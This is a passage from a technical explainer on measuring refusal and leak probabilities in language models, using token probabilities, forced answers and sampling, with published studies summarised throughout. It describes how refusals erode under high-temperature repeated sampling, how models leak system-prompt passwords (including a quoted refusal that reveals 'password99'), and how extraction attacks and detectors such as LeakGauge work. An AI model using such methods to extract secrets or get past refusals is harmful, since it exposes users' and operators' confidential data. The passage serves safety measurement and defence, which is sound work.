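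Another model might treat "marigold" as a single token with a probability of 1.9%. It would produce the password just as often, but its average per token would be 1.9% instead of 27%. The average per byte avoids this problem because the word is eight bytes long under any tokeniser.

Both averages still rise when an answer has a long, predictable ending. If the password had seven more tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole string would fall slightly to 1.8%, but the average per token would jump to 67%.

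The ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. Here, the instructions made the password 960 times as likely. The ratio is useful for measuring the effect of a prompt, but it doesn't show how often the model would leak the password.

The best score for choosing between answers depends on the questions. Holtzman and colleagues obtained these accuracies with the largest GPT-3:

| Test | Probability of the string | Average per token | Ratio to a neutral prompt |
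|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The average may work better on HellaSwag because the wrong endings are machine-written and odd in themselves, so a model can give them a low probability regardless of how well they fit the passage. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which have a high probability even without the question.

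The ratio gave the best or joint best result on 62% to 87% of their test sets, depending on the model's size. But Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models they tested, so its advantage may be limited to older models and to prompts that don't show the choices.

To work out how often a model would produce a particular secret, researchers need the unadjusted probability. They can also use it to estimate how easily someone could extract memorised training text.

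### Following an alternative

The alternatives in a breakdown are single tokens, and the first token of an answer doesn't determine the rest. For example, "Sure" might begin "Sure, here it is" or "Sure, but I can't share that". To find out what answers an alternative can lead to, a researcher has to append it to the text and let the model continue, preferably many times.

Suppose a model's reply can open with "I" (90%), "Sure" (6%) or "The" (4%), and the model goes on to refuse in 99%, 50% and 80% of those cases, respectively. The probability of a refusal is then 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.06 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.80, or 95.3%. Using the probability of "I" alone as the estimate would give 90%, which leaves out refusals that open with "Sure" or "The" and includes some replies that open with "I" but go on to comply.

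Supplying a rare alternative also saves work: 30 replies that begin with "mar" take 30 runs instead of about 1,500.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues applied this procedure to every position of an answer in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They recorded one answer from GPT-3.5, returned to each position and appended each token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten tokens. They sampled 30 continuations for each token and used a second model to extract the final answers. They then weighted these answers by probability to get the distribution of possible final answers at each position.

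In one answer, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia", the start of the wrong name Mia Sara. The probability then shifted almost entirely to the wrong name. The model's confidence in its final answer would have been about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last. In a word problem, the most likely result was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by".

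Bigelow and colleagues looked for such abrupt changes in about 30 answers for each of seven tasks. They found at least one in 63% of the answers to a letter puzzle, 43% for MMLU, 27% for school maths, 7% for short stories and none for a simple coin-flip task. They argue that safety tests could be brittle for the same reason, but they did not test refusals or secrets. Their method would also never follow the first token of "marigold", because its 2% probability is below the 5% cutoff.

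Each answer took about a million tokens to analyse, and 30 continuations give noisy estimates. If half of all continuations lead to a given result, a sample of 30 has a standard error of 9 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with 200 continuations per alternative, and on two questions with 1,000. They used two 8-billion-parameter models. As they added samples, most of the small movements from one position to the next faded at the rate expected if they were due to chance, while sharp jumps remained at a few positions.

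They could then use fewer samples by pooling neighbouring positions between the jumps. When they resampled at every fourth token, pooling made 30 continuations about as informative as 100. But at the largest jumps, which are of most interest, pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. With 30 continuations, resampling at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth also blurred the jumps, more than doubling the error around them.

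### Looking for the deciding tokens

A researcher can calculate entropy from the distribution without generating any continuations, so it seems to offer a shortcut. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it at more than a million positions while Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, worked on competition maths. About half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, meaning one token was almost certain. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is roughly the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" had high entropy on average, while word endings and pieces of formulas had low entropy.

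To test whether the uncertain positions matter more, they changed the temperature separately for the most uncertain fifth of positions and for the rest. Lowering it at the uncertain positions hurt the model's results more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the uncertain positions did much less harm than raising it elsewhere, which could reduce the output to nonsense. They also trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and updated them only on the most uncertain fifth of tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7.7 and 11.0 points higher on two years of a maths competition than when trained on every token. An 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way.

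These experiments show that the uncertain positions matter as a group, but not that any one of them decides the answer, since the uncertainty at a given position may be only about phrasing. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most planning tokens, which set out the next stage of a solution, have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are planning tokens.

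Researchers also disagree about what deciding tokens look like. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that branches from an initial answer and takes a majority vote among the results. The method branches most often at brackets, digits and operators, not at words like "however". On one maths competition, 83% of its branching points fall inside or directly after a key step.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, measured how much the choice of token at an uncertain position affects the chance of a correct answer. They took 500 maths problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts, and picked one position in each solution from the 5% with the highest entropy. They then generated 128 continuations from every token that had a probability of at least 1% at that position. The success rate differed by an average of 7.3 percentage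 points between the best and worst token at a position, and by more than 14.1 points at only a tenth of positions.

Chance could account for much of that difference. If five tokens all led to success half the time, 128 continuations of each would still show an average gap of about 10 percentage points between the best and the worst. If they all succeeded 90% of the time, the gap would be about 6 points. Some of the difference seems real, because Yang and colleagues could partly predict from the model's internal state which token would do better. Their prediction could beat one based on the tokens' probabilities or ranks, so the most probable token at a position isn't necessarily the one most likely to lead to success.

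### Drawing the branches

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose one first token has a probability of 60% but leads to ten equally likely answers, while another has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same answer. Greedy decoding picks the 60% token and ends with an answer that has a probability of only 6%, missing the one with 40%. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the most probable partial answers at each step.

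Spinner and colleagues built a tool that draws the tree with the probability of each branch. To check whether the runners-up contain anything useful, they gave two models prompts about topics such as countries and counted relevant words. In trees up to 100 tokens deep, the first runner-up branches contained more of these words than the main branch in all four combinations of model and prompt, by 41 to 27 in the largest case. A tree has only one main branch but can have many first runners-up, so part of the difference may be because the runners-up contain more text in total.

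One tree also showed an instruction backfiring. When Spinner and colleagues asked a small model which red berries grow on low green bushes, "raspberries" was not among its top three predictions. After they told it not to use the word "raspberries", "raspberries" became its most likely answer.

A beam search tree keeps only probable strings, so it would usually omit a secret whose first token has a 2% probability. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, a tool that starts from complete sampled answers instead. It merges the answers where their text overlaps and separates them where they diverge, so a reader can follow each branch to its end. Reif, Yang and colleagues designed it after interviewing 13 researchers who use language models, because people who see one output at a time tend to generalise too much from it. Two paths through the graph can still express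 the same thing, so a further step would be to group the sampled answers by meaning.

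## Reading a refusal

"Refusal probability" can mean the probability that a reply starts with a certain token, that it starts with a certain phrase, or that the model declines the request in any wording. A breakdown contains the token's probability, and multiplying the token probabilities along a forced answer gives the probability of the phrase. Safety researchers usually want to know how often the model declines, which depends on all the replies it might write.

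The three can differ widely for a single prompt, as in this invented example:

| Opening of the reply | Probability | Share of these replies that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't" | 40% | 100% |
| "I'm sorry" | 20% | 90% |
| "I'd be happy to" | 10% | 0% |
| "Sorry" | 5% | 100% |
| "It sounds like" | 10% | 80% |
| "Here" | 15% | 10% |

Multiplying the two columns and adding the results gives a refusal probability of 72.5%. A researcher who read only the token "I" would report 70%. Scoring the phrase "I can't" would give 40%, and adding up "I can't", "I'm sorry" and "Sorry" would give 65%. The single token comes closest only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. It includes the 12% of replies that start with "I" and then help, and it leaves out the 14.5% that refuse with a different opening.

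### Adding up first tokens

The most widely copied estimate comes from an appendix by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They were testing how many different changes to a model's internal state affected its refusals, and writing out a full reply each time would have been slow. They noticed that each model opens its refusals with a few stock phrases. For each model family they therefore chose a set R of tokens that begin those phrases, and added up the tokens' probabilities at the first answer position:

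P_refusal = Σ p_t, over all tokens t in R

They then took the log-odds, which they called the refusal metric:

refusal metric = ln( P_refusal / (1 − P_refusal) )

For the Gemma, Yi, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the set R contains only one token, which begins "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". For the Qwen models it contains two, because those models also begin refusals with "As an AI".

Written in logits, the metric is a difference between two groups of tokens, since the softmax denominator cancels:

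refusal metric = ln Σ exp(z_t) over R − ln Σ exp(z_t) over all other tokens

A researcher can calculate it without knowing the probability of every token in the vocabulary. If the tokens in R are among the 20 alternatives that a commercial interface returns, adding their probabilities gives P_refusal, and subtracting P_refusal from 1 gives the total probability of all other tokens.

The log-odds make differences near 0 and 1 visible, but they rank prompts in the same order as the plain probability, so they don't separate refusals from helpful replies any better. A single extreme prompt can also distort their average. Suppose nine prompts have a refusal probability of 60% and a tenth has one in a million. The average probability is 54%, but the average log-odds is −1.02, which corresponds to 27%. Arditi and colleagues averaged the metric over prompts when they compared changes to a model,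 so a large effect on a few prompts could count for more than a moderate effect on many.

They also used the metric to clean their data, removing harmful requests that scored below 0 (a probability of 50%) and harmless ones that scored above 0. The metric therefore gave the expected result on every remaining request, so its performance on them can't show how often it fails. The paper presents the metric as a fast substitute and recommends generating a full reply and judging it when accuracy matters.

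Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on Llama-3 8B Instruct in *SDialog*, a paper about a toolkit for building and studying conversational agents. On harmful requests, "I" had an average probability of 0.95 at the first position. On harmless requests, the openings varied much more. The highest average was only 0.26, for "Here", so the average for "I" could not have been higher than that.

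That is a large difference, but an average of 0.95 could arise in two ways. The model might give "I" a probability of about 95% on every harmful request. Or it might be almost certain to open with "I" on 19 requests out of 20 and almost certain not to on the twentieth, which it would probably answer. A safety researcher would care most about that twentieth request, so the probabilities for individual prompts matter more than their average.

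Treating "I" as the sign of a refusal also causes errors on harmless requests. A model asked for a diary entry or a cover letter may open with "I" almost every time, and the metric would count this as a firm refusal. Reading the next one or two tokens usually shows whether the model is refusing, because "I can't" and "I'd be happy to" differ right after "I".

### Scoring one phrase

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, measured refusals by the log-probability of a whole phrase, "I can't". They were studying how individual training examples change the refusals of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and needed one number per prompt. They supplied the phrase as a forced answer in two spellings, one for each common apostrophe character, and added the two probabilities before taking the logarithm:

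Y = ln( P("I can't" | x) + P("I can’t" | x) )

Neither spelling is the beginning of the other, so the sum is valid.

They compared their estimates with what the model wrote, which many users of such estimates don't do. They generated replies to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and had a language model and human reviewers label each reply. The model refused 3,516 prompts, or 32%, and "I can't" accounted for about 88% of those refusals. But the AUROC of the log-probability was only 0.764, so the refused prompt had the lower score in about 24% of random pairs of one refused and one answered prompt.

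The 88% describes refusals alone, while AUROC compares refusals with answered prompts, but the two figures are still hard to reconcile. Even if the 12% of refusals with other wordings all scored lower than every answered prompt, they would account for only 12 of the 24 percentage points of wrongly ordered pairs. In the remaining wrongly ordered pairs, the model would have given "I can't" a higher probability on a prompt it answered than on one where it began its reply with those words, which should be rare.

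Another result is equally hard to reconcile with the 88%. Habibi and colleagues report low log-probabilities even on refused prompts. They trained a simple regression to predict the log-probability from the model's internal features, and the cutoffs that best separated refusals from other replies were between −25.7 and −28.2. Taken literally, these correspond to probabilities between about 1 in 150 billion and 1 in 1.7 trillion, yet the model opened roughly 28% of its replies with this phrase. One possible explanation is that the cutoffs apply to the regression's predictions, which may be far from the true values. A difference between how the researchers formatted prompts for scoring and for generation could also explain both oddities, though nothing in the paper confirms this.

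Researchers can check whether they scored a phrase correctly by comparing the result with the model's own reply. If a model using greedy decoding begins its reply with "I can't", scoring "I can't" as a forced answer must give rank 0 at every position, except in rare cases where rounding reverses a near tie. Any other result means the researcher scored the phrase in the wrong place, with the wrong spelling or under a different template.

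### Adding up a list of phrases

A list of refusals covers more wordings than one phrase does. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, define the refusal probability as the total for a fixed list S:

P_refuse(x) = Σ P(y | x), over all phrases y in S

The list runs from short openings such as "I cannot" to long stock sentences about the limits of an AI language model.

They used the sum to study over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests, and tracked the sum for three prompts during training. One asked what happens when a hurricane forms, another how to eliminate jobs at a company, and the third about "terminating" people the user dislikes. The refusal probabilities for the last two rose and fell together. Even the hurricane question's refusal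 probability reached about 10% early and midway through training.

With greedy decoding, a model with a refusal probability of 10% would normally still answer, so the transcript would not show that probability. The sum can therefore show a drift towards refusal before any reply changes. But Lu and colleagues plotted only one prompt of each kind, and in two larger models the ordinary prompt's refusal probability fluctuated only slightly, so the 10% may not be typical.

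The size of the sum is also uncertain because the list appears to include both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", which would count some replies twice. This matters less for the paper's comparison over time, which uses the same list throughout, but it makes the 10% hard to interpret as a frequency.

### Using the whole distribution

Researchers can train a classifier on the scores of all possible first tokens, so they don't have to choose which words signal a refusal. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) used these scores to recognise harmful prompts. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) wanted to save computation by stopping stock replies before the model writes them out. They collected about 3,000 chats in four classes: refusals, replies to thanks, replies to greetings and ordinary conversation. They recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of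 each answer and assigned each chat to the most common class among its three nearest neighbours.

Accuracy was at least 99.4% for three small models and 99.8% for two reasoning models. For the reasoning models, the researchers inserted an empty thinking block so that the reading came from the start of the reply. With only the top 20 log-probabilities available, accuracy was still 97.4% for GPT-4o and 97.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

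These figures probably overstate how well the method detects refusals. Kainan and Zychlinski labelled a chat as a refusal if its last request came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts. They didn't check whether the model refused, so a harmful request that it answered would still count as a refusal. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models they tested, did not refuse 37.3% of the harmful prompts in the experiment by Habibi and colleagues, which included disguised requests. AdvBench's requests are more direct, so the model may have refused nearly all of them, but we can't confirm that from the accuracy figure.

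The dataset also contains harmful requests in two versions, one alone and one after an invented harmless exchange. An ordinary random split can put one version in the training data and the other in the test data, which makes the test easier.

The first token can show that the model is about to decline, but not why. Some of the errors were ordinary requests that landed near the refusals because they referred to something missing, such as an instruction to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence below it. The model had to decline because it had nothing to translate, and its answer opened like a safety refusal. In another trial, a system prompt that forbade a recipe for Black Forest cake moved the reading for that recipe towards the refusals.

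Kainan and Zychlinski describe a different approach by Jain and colleagues, who put a special refusal token before refusals in the training data. The trained model produces this token before it declines, so the token's probability measures refusal however the refusal is worded. A developer can make refusals more or less frequent by changing how probable the token must be to count as a refusal. Ordinary models have no such token, and a model trained to use one could still produce it and then answer the request.

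The estimates fail in different places:

| Estimate | Wrongly counts as refusals | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen first tokens | Helpful replies with the same first word | Refusals with any other first word |
| One phrase | Rare sentences such as "I can't recommend it enough" | Every other wording |
| List of phrases | Replies that apologise and then help | Unlisted wordings |
| Classifier on all first-token scores | Depends on how researchers labelled the training examples | Changes of course later in the reply |

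### Refusals with unusual openings

Whether a model opens its refusals with "I" depends on how its developers trained it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, demonstrated this by fine-tuning the same base models on differently arranged refusals. They took 256 harmful requests with refusals and separated each refusal into a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons for declining. They then moved, removed or replaced the stock sentence and added 1,024 ordinary examples. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

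| Refusals in the training data | Complied with harmful requests | Answered harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 2% | 39% |
| Stock sentence in the middle | 3% | 58% |
| Stock sentence at the end | 2% | 60% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2% | 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 71% |

The harmful requests come from AdvBench and the others from XSTest, a test for over-refusal. All five versions declined nearly every harmful request, but a metric based on "I" would work only for the version in the top row. When asked how to blow up a house, the version trained on reasons alone begins by calling this illegal and dangerous, and it never apologises or mentions what it can't do. A model trained to thank the user would probably open its refusals with "Thank", which looks like the start of a helpful reply. In both cases the metric could give a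 refusal probability near zero for a model that reliably declines.

Kim and Kim also measured entropy at the first answer position. For both harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful, it was lower in the model trained on stock sentences and reasons than in the one trained on reasons alone. The model with lower entropy also refused more requests it should have answered. Part of the difference in entropy may reflect wording. If all the refusals in the training data start with the same sentence, the model has fewer likely openings, even if it is no more certain to refuse. Low entropy at the first position is therefore poor evidence that a model has recognised a request as harmful.

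Released models also refuse in unexpected ways. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) built a list of refusal openings for each of seven open models by adding openings from the model's own refusals to a standard list. They tested the lists on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts and used a panel of three classifier models to judge the replies. The lists missed 2.5% of the refusals by Llama-3.1-8B but 20.3% of those by Qwen2.5-7B, although they rarely matched a reply that wasn't a refusal.

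The failures on Qwen2.5-7B are surprising because its refusals seemed so uniform. On direct harmful requests from JailbreakBench, one of the three prompt sources, 87 of its 91 refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". The full test also included 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests and harmless prompts that resemble them. A list of openings that works on direct requests may therefore fail on subtler ones.

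Most of the missed refusals opened with a deflection, an objection or an unlisted way of declining. Only 4.3% began by complying and declined later. Howard and colleagues stopped every reply after 128 tokens, so late refusals may be more common in longer answers. A researcher has to let the model continue to find them.

### Partial help

Some replies are hard to classify even from their full text. In an example from Kim and Kim, a user asks how to shoot a goal in football. The model apologises, explains that it has no physical abilities, and then gives tips on shooting. A first-token metric, a list of phrases and a search for "I'm sorry" would all classify this as a refusal. Many users would consider it an answer, but Kim and Kim call it pseudo-compliance and don't count it as compliance.

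Habibi and colleagues used finer categories. Their labels include four kinds of refusal, such as redirecting the user or declining only part of the request, and five kinds of compliance, such as help with a disclaimer. The labelling model's labels closely matched the reviewers' on a sample of 100 replies. But researchers who report a single refusal rate still have to decide which of these kinds count as refusals.

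That decision can change the result as much as the choice of estimate. Kim and Kim applied several standards to the model trained on reasons alone. Its compliance rate on XSTest was 81% under a judging prompt designed for safety tests, 71% under one designed to catch partial refusals, and 74% according to human evaluators. On OKTest, a similar test, the figures were 75%, 60% and 58%, in the same order. So a gap of ten percentage points between a refusal probability and a measured refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean the estimate is wrong.

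Searching full replies for refusal phrases also has a weakness, because it doesn't show whether a reply is coherent or harmful. Arditi and colleagues, who counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, acknowledged this and so also had a second model, Llama Guard 2, judge whether each reply was safe. The two scores measure different things, since a reply can apologise and still contain harmful material, or help with a request and contain none.

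### How much the opening decides

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions token by token and found that the training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the output. This is partly why first-token estimates work as well as they do.

In a forced answer that complies with a harmful request, the low probabilities should therefore be concentrated at the start, where the safety training acts. Ranks near 0 further along, as with the last pieces of "marigold", are weak evidence that the model would have complied. A high rank at the start isn't enough either, because refusal training can leave an unwanted continuation near the top of the ranking while reducing its probability to almost nothing.

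The model's internal state holds more information about the coming refusal than its choice of words does. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state at the last prompt token, which also produces the scores for the first answer token. The classifier predicted whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding with an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996 on all seven models. Habibi and colleagues obtained 0.764 with "I can't", but they used another model and other prompts, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that a phrase can score poorly because of its wording or how researchers measured it, even if the model's internal state already clearly indicates a refusal.

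### Refusals under random sampling

Howard and colleagues tested how firm refusals are when a program draws tokens at random. They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each, each with a different random seed. They repeated this at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, using filters that remove very unlikely tokens.

At a temperature of 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the replies were still refusals, ranging from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench. The remaining replies were not all dangerous, since some were incoherent and some answered harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused under greedy decoding.

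Repeated sampling makes occasional failures matter more. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts received at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal in ten attempts. If a prompt has a refusal probability p and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one other reply in n draws is:

1 − pⁿ

For p = 99%, that is about 10% in ten draws and 63% in a hundred. For p = 99.9%, it is about 1% in ten draws and 10% in a hundred. The difference between 99% and 99.9% is therefore substantial for a service that answers the same request many times, though it looks trivial in a list of probabilities.

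If every prompt had the average refusal rate of 91.9%, about 57% of prompts would have received at least one reply that wasn't a refusal in ten draws. The observed shares are much lower. Incoherent replies explain part of the gap, since they lower the average refusal rate but don't count as coherent replies that help. The rest would make sense if failures were concentrated in a minority of borderline prompts and the model refused the others almost every time. Checking this would require a breakdown by prompt, because the average can be the same whether failures are concentrated or spread evenly.

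Sampling changes the wording of refusals more often than it removes them. At a temperature of 2.0, Qwen2.5-7B departed from the greedy opening within four tokens in 43% of its replies to refused JailbreakBench prompts. About half of those replies no longer matched any listed refusal opening. Yet 93.4% of the model's replies on this benchmark were still refusals, so roughly one reply in seven must have refused in words that the list didn't cover. A researcher who relied on the list would have greatly overestimated how many refusals the higher temperature removed.

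Howard and colleagues designed a safeguard that relies on the regularity of greedy refusals. Their program first generates a few tokens greedily. If these match a known refusal opening, it completes and returns the greedy refusal. Otherwise it discards them and samples a reply at the chosen temperature. This raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for prompts the model doesn't refuse. The safeguard can preserve only refusals that the model would give under greedy decoding, including mistaken ones.

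A small number of samples is weak evidence that a refusal is firm. If a model refuses in ten out of ten samples, the chance of some other reply could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Thirty refusals out of thirty lower that limit to about 10%, and lowering it below 1% takes roughly 300 refusals in a row.

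## Reading a leak

A language model can leak information from its prompt, such as a password or a private document, or from its training data, such as someone's phone number or most of a novel. Almost any current chat model can copy a password from its prompt, so the main question there is how likely it is to do so. With training data, a researcher must first find out whether the model has memorised the text, and then how likely the model is to write it out. A model can have memorised a page and still give it such a low probability that no user will ever see it.

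### Refusals that contain the secret

A model can leak a secret while refusing a request. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 500 scenarios in which a model's instructions contain a password and a piece of confidential information, which the model may reveal only to a user who gives the password. In one of the paper's examples of failure, a user has forgotten the password and asks where a secret trip is going. The model replies that it can't say "without the password, which is 'password99'". An estimate based on the reply's opening words would count this as a firm refusal.

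When users didn't give the password, Qwen3-4B revealed the password in 36% of its replies but the protected information in only 1.6%. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 13.6% and 1.2%. None of the OpenAI and Google models revealed the password when users simply asked for the information. Sam and colleagues counted leaks by searching each reply for the exact password, so a hint or a misspelling would not count.

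These figures also exclude the models' reasoning, which often contained confidential information too. Turning reasoning on made the final replies slightly more likely to reveal secrets. The share of Qwen3-4B's replies that revealed neither the password nor the information fell from 70.4% to 63.4%. Because some services show the reasoning to users, anyone who reports a leak probability needs to state whether it covers the reasoning.

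### The password game

Schwarzer and Niekum measured leaks with a simpler test called the password game. The system prompt contains a one-token password and an instruction never to reveal it, and each user message is an attempt to get it. They base the score on the exact probability that the next token is the password, measured at the first token of the reply with thinking switched off. This avoids the position error described earlier.

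This probability is a lower limit on the leak probability, because it covers only replies that open with the password. To see how much it leaves out, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from Qwen3-4B before they trained it. The model leaked the password in 388 of them (4.8%). In 170 of those 388 (44%), the password appeared only after the first token, so even a perfectly accurate first-token score would have missed them.

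The gap matters most when developers train a model to lower the score. The model could learn to begin with a few harmless words and leak the password afterwards, which would lower the score without making the secret safer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in two versions of the model, one trained directly against leaks and one trained with their own method. Neither leaked the password in any of its 8,064 replies.

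Finding zero leaks in 8,064 samples is good evidence that training had not just moved the leaks to later positions, but much weaker evidence about how small the remaining risk is. If the samples were independent, that result would still be compatible with a leak probability of about 0.04%. In the main experiment, on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, both kinds of training lowered the highest first-token leak probability on new passwords by about 40 orders of magnitude. Sampling could not feasibly confirm a reduction that large for whole replies.

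A breakdown also gives the probability, at every position of a sampled reply, that the password would have come next, even if the reply never leaks it. For a one-token password, a researcher can add up these probabilities until the reply ends or the password appears. Averaging this sum over many sampled replies estimates the leak probability. Suppose a sampled reply is "I can't share the password with you", and the password has a probability of 0.1% at the first position, 0.4% after the word "password" and almost none elsewhere. The sum for this reply is about 0.5%, although it contains no leak. The estimate can still miss a rare opening that leads to most of the leaks. If "The password is" begins one reply in 1,000, a sample of 100 replies will probably not include it.

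### Scoring a statement of disclosure

Another approach is to score a sentence that announces a leak. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, built a detector called LeakGauge that does this before the model writes anything:

1. It takes the full input, including the hidden instructions and the user's message, and appends a fixed sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt".
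2. It runs the model once over the whole text, which scores the sentence as a forced answer.
3. It collects the log-probability of each token in the sentence.
4. It passes these numbers to a very small neural network, which returns a risk score between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained the small network on inputs labelled as attacks or ordinary questions. They also tried a version that appends the first 20 tokens of the secret text itself, which is closer to the forced answers described so far. They tested both versions on eleven models with between 8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. In some tests the secret was in the system prompt, and in others it was in documents that the system had retrieved for the model. The table gives the range of AUROC across the eleven models when both the attacks and the secrets were new to the detector:

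| Text that the detector scores | Secret in the system prompt | Secret in retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of disclosure | 0.944–0.991 | 0.965–0.999 |
| Opening words of the secret | 0.813–0.962 | 0.830–0.979 |
| Last 20 tokens of the input, nothing appended | 0.545–0.887 | 0.551–0.982 |

The statement of disclosure did better on every model. One reason may be that an attack can succeed without making the secret's first words the most likely continuation. The model might first write "Sure, here are my instructions", or translate or summarise the secret. Zhang and colleagues trained the detectors on attacks that ask for an exact copy and tested them on attacks that ask for the content in another form. In this test, the statement averaged 0.939 and the opening words averaged 0.829.

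They also translated the secrets into five languages, but kept the attacks and the appended text in English. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the one model in this test:

| Scored text | English | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese | Arabic | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of disclosure | 0.975 | 0.952 | 0.983 | 0.974 | 0.985 | 0.954 |
| Opening words of the secret | 0.923 | 0.825 | 0.647 | 0.662 | 0.719 | 0.714 |

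The low figures in the second row are partly due to the design. When the secret was in Japanese, the detector still scored the English version of its opening words, which the prompt no longer contained. A developer who knew the Japanese text could score that instead, so 0.647 is the result when the scored words don't match the secret. The statement of disclosure avoids this problem because it doesn't mention the secret's content.

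LeakGauge detects attempts to cause a leak, whether or not they succeed. Its training labels depend only on the user's message, so an attack that the model firmly refuses should still get a high risk score, and a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model has a 90% chance of leaking.

Some of the detector's success may also have little to do with leaks. In the system-prompt tests, all the ordinary messages were factual questions, while the attacks were mostly instructions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the statement with an unrelated sentence about planning a weekend trip, AUROC fell by an average of 0.178, to around 0.8, so even an unrelated sentence can partly separate the two kinds of message.

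A further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct connects the risk score to actual leaks. The researchers divided attacks into those that made the model reproduce at least half of the secret text and those that didn't. They averaged the model's internal state over each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with leaking. They then steered the model by adding varying amounts of this direction to its internal state. Steering towards leaking generally raised both the score and the share of the secret in the reply, and steering away lowered both. The score therefore responds to something that also affects leaking, at least in this model. But the score can't be used to tell which attacks will succeed. Without steering, attacks had an average score equivalent to 0.94, while the replies contained on average only about half of the secret text.

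As a filter for incoming messages, LeakGauge added about 10 milliseconds per request and caught 96.3% of attacks when allowed to flag 5% of ordinary messages. That false alarm rate could be a problem where attacks are rare. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, the filter would raise about 50 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Exposure

When the secret is in the training data rather than the prompt, a researcher has to find out whether the model has stored it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced a widely used test for this in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They added canaries, invented strings with a fixed format and random content, to a model's training data. After training, they checked how highly the model ranked each canary among other strings of the same format. They also used the method on Smart Compose, a Google text-completion system trained on billions of sequences.

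The measure is called exposure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses it to test fine-tuned models, gives this formula:

exposure = log₂|Y| − log₂ r

Here |Y| is the number of candidate strings, each a complete string, and r is the rank of the true one among them, counted from 1. The ranks in a breakdown are among single tokens instead.

Suppose the canary is "The code is 4071", where 4071 was picked at random from the 10,000 four-digit codes. A researcher can score each code as a forced answer. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is 13.3, the maximum for 10,000 candidates. At rank 100 the exposure is 6.6, and at rank 5,000 it is 1.

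If a code is random and the model has learned nothing about it, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of an exposure of at least e is about 2⁻ᵉ. An exposure of 10 or more would occur by luck about once in 1,000 canaries. This baseline doesn't work for secrets that people choose, because a model may rank "1234" highly without having seen anyone's code.

Exposure can reveal memorisation long before the model would write the code. *Unmasking the Secret Code* uses it to detect slight increases in probability that don't show up in generated text. But like any rank, exposure is a poor guide to how likely a leak is. A model might give 9,999 codes a probability of one in a million each and the true code two in a million. The true code would have the maximum exposure but appear only about once in 500,000 samples. The maximum also grows with the number of candidates, so exposures from different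 candidate sets aren't directly comparable.

### Extraction probability

Researchers often test how likely a model is to reproduce memorised text by giving it the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it continues correctly. The usual test runs greedy decoding once and records success or failure. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) instead calculated the probability of the correct continuation by multiplying its token probabilities.

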